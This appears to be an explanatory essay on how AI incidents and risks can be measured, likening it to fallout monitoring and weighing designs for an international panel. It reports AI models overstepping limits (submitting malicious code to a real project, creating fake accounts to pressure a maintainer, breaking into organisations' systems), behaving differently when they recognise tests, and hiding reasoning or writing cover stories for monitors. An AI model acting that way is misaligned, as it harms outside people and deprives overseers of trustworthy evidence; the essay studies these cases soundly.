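The UK AISI can still publish results that embarrass a developer. In August 2026 the institute reported on tests in which it had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and that the model ran without the safeguards of the general release. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected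 real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

Forty-three runs were enough to reveal behaviour that occurred in about a fifth of them. If a model did something dangerous in only one run in a thousand, the chance of seeing it at least once would be:

1 − 0.999⁴³ ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent

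Developers have far more runs to search, so rare failures are much more likely to turn up in their records than in an outsider's test.

### How many incidents go uncounted

Public incident databases mostly depend on the press. Anyone can submit a published report to the non-profit AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already in the database. The OECD uses software to find incidents in news stories. Neither method can find an incident that nobody has made public. The number of entries can also rise because journalists take more interest in AI, just as cancer diagnoses rose around Three Mile Island when worried residents went for check-ups.

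Nobody knows how many incidents the databases miss, because nobody has a full count to compare them with. Even a developer searching its own records can miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, and announced them on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January.

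The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Many similar break-ins are therefore unlikely to remain in those records. But a search for internet access would miss sabotage inside the company, and one version of Claude was judging the conduct of other versions.

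All four break-ins affected other organisations, as the Hugging Face one did, so evidence of them existed outside Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic identified them and told the people affected. An organisation that notices an intruder has little reason to suspect an AI system, because human hackers try to break in every day. Similarly, a chemist who noticed extra cerium on a filter in 1957 would have blamed a bomb test, because those were common too.

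People who agree that an incident occurred may still disagree about its cause. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected the tests to the internet, not as a sign of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz reports that the company later retreated from the letter, and that Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better. Counting incidents cannot settle such a dispute, and METR's June progress report (2026) instead rated them on two scales, one for how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and one for how deceptive it had been.

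### What staff know

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher, Marks, who said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that researchers could only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Axios' *AI+* (2026) describes an earlier round of departures and warnings in February at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

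Coxon had direct knowledge of what colleagues said in private, so the post is good evidence that they were afraid, but much weaker evidence that they were right. The researchers read the same papers and talk to one another every day, so agreement among ten of them counts for less than ten independent forecasts would. Some people suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon denied this, and the resignation makes it less likely.

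Coxon did not allege misconduct either. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety, but feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks. Some of Mills's sources were harsher, saying that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Published grades are unlikely to settle which of them is right. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave Anthropic a C+, the best mark of any company, but it grades policies, governance and disclosures, which can look the same whether or not managers follow the policies under pressure.

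Staff accounts are most useful when they point to something that others can check. Medvedev's story convinced few specialists until he and the Oak Ridge team found the contaminated lakes described in published papers. An employee of an AI company could similarly name an internal test, the date of a decision or a model that the company had not mentioned, and an investigator with access could then ask for the relevant file.

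The law protects some of these disclosures. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who work on the most serious risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The act does not protect employees who take the same information to a newspaper or the UN panel, or staff whose jobs don't involve those risks, such as an engineer who discovers a hidden incident by chance. In the EU, whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

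Contracts can stop people from speaking even when the law does not. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Former employees today can probably say more about their fears than about the evidence behind them, because that evidence is usually confidential.

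### Looking for an equivalent of strontium-90

UNSCEAR could use strontium-90 to estimate the dose from bomb tests without help from the governments responsible. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power. Data centres are too large to hide from satellites, they need grid connections and building permits, and few companies make the chips. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much electrical power large AI sites can draw.

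Electricity can give a limit on the computing. Suppose that a site draws one gigawatt and that each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1,400 watts. The site can run about:

10⁹ ÷ 1,400 ≈ 700,000 chips

If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds, the total is:

700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁷ operations

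This is 24 times the amount of training at which SB 53 begins to apply. An outsider could therefore tell that the owner was able to train a frontier model, but not whether it had done so, because the same electricity might have gone to answering customers' questions or to failed experiments.

Even a correct figure for the computing used in training would not show what the model can do. Physics fixed the yield of strontium from fission for every country and year, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed suggests how quickly the relation between computing and ability can change. Measurements of power and chips are better suited to showing that a company or country is not training large models at all, since that requires showing only that its site is too small.

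A model's outputs are closer to what a panel wants to know, but they don't spread by themselves as fallout did. An unreleased model's outputs leave the company when someone publishes them, as with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or when the model gets out, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The developer chooses what to publish, and a model gets out by accident, so neither route gives a representative sample.

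### When the thing measured can react

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, whereas strontium decays at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the UK institute replayed the Mythos 5 scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said that attacking would be harmful when the institute asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at spotting tests, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

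Anthropic's risk report acknowledges as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. To find out whether a model has noticed a test, researchers have relied partly on reading its written reasoning. But Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. At Mayak only people could falsify the records, but METR has warned that AI systems could also cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

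Unlike the iodine-131 from Fukushima, a stored AI model does not decay, so researchers could test today's systems again in ten years with better methods. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the trained parameters of its released models, and of those it uses heavily internally, for as long as the company exists. The promise would cover Model 2, but it does not give outsiders the right to test it.

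### Which kind of body to copy

Several proposals for an AI panel have started from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which, like UNSCEAR, reviews research without setting rules. In October 2023 a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, suggested a similar international panel on AI safety. While diplomats were negotiating the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) argued in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that its design had to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke thinks the panel could give governments a shared base of evidence if it manages this balance.

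UNSCEAR's history supports part of this case. Cold War rivals accepted its estimates of fallout, and it probably helped that their own scientists sat on the committee. But the committee also had shared units and measurements from many countries. AI has no accepted unit of danger comparable to the sievert, and private companies hold much of the data, so giving every government a seat on a panel would not by itself give the panel the evidence it needs.

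Cotra's argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) counts against copying any body whose main job is to review. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside investigators to help produce the concrete evidence that is missing and publish it as fully as they can. Publication lets competitors copy methods that work, since they can rarely share details in private. It also brings in scientists who gain less from faster AI and lets everyone judge the investigators' work.

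Companies have reasons besides embarrassment to resist disclosure and outside access. Full publication could help competitors build stronger models sooner, which many of the evaluators want to prevent. Giving more outsiders access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to some public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Cotra accepts that some cuts are unavoidable and that METR did not publish everything about its methods in the Hugging Face case. But Cotra writes that a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as the people who wrote it, which readers of the heavily cut acceleration study cannot do.
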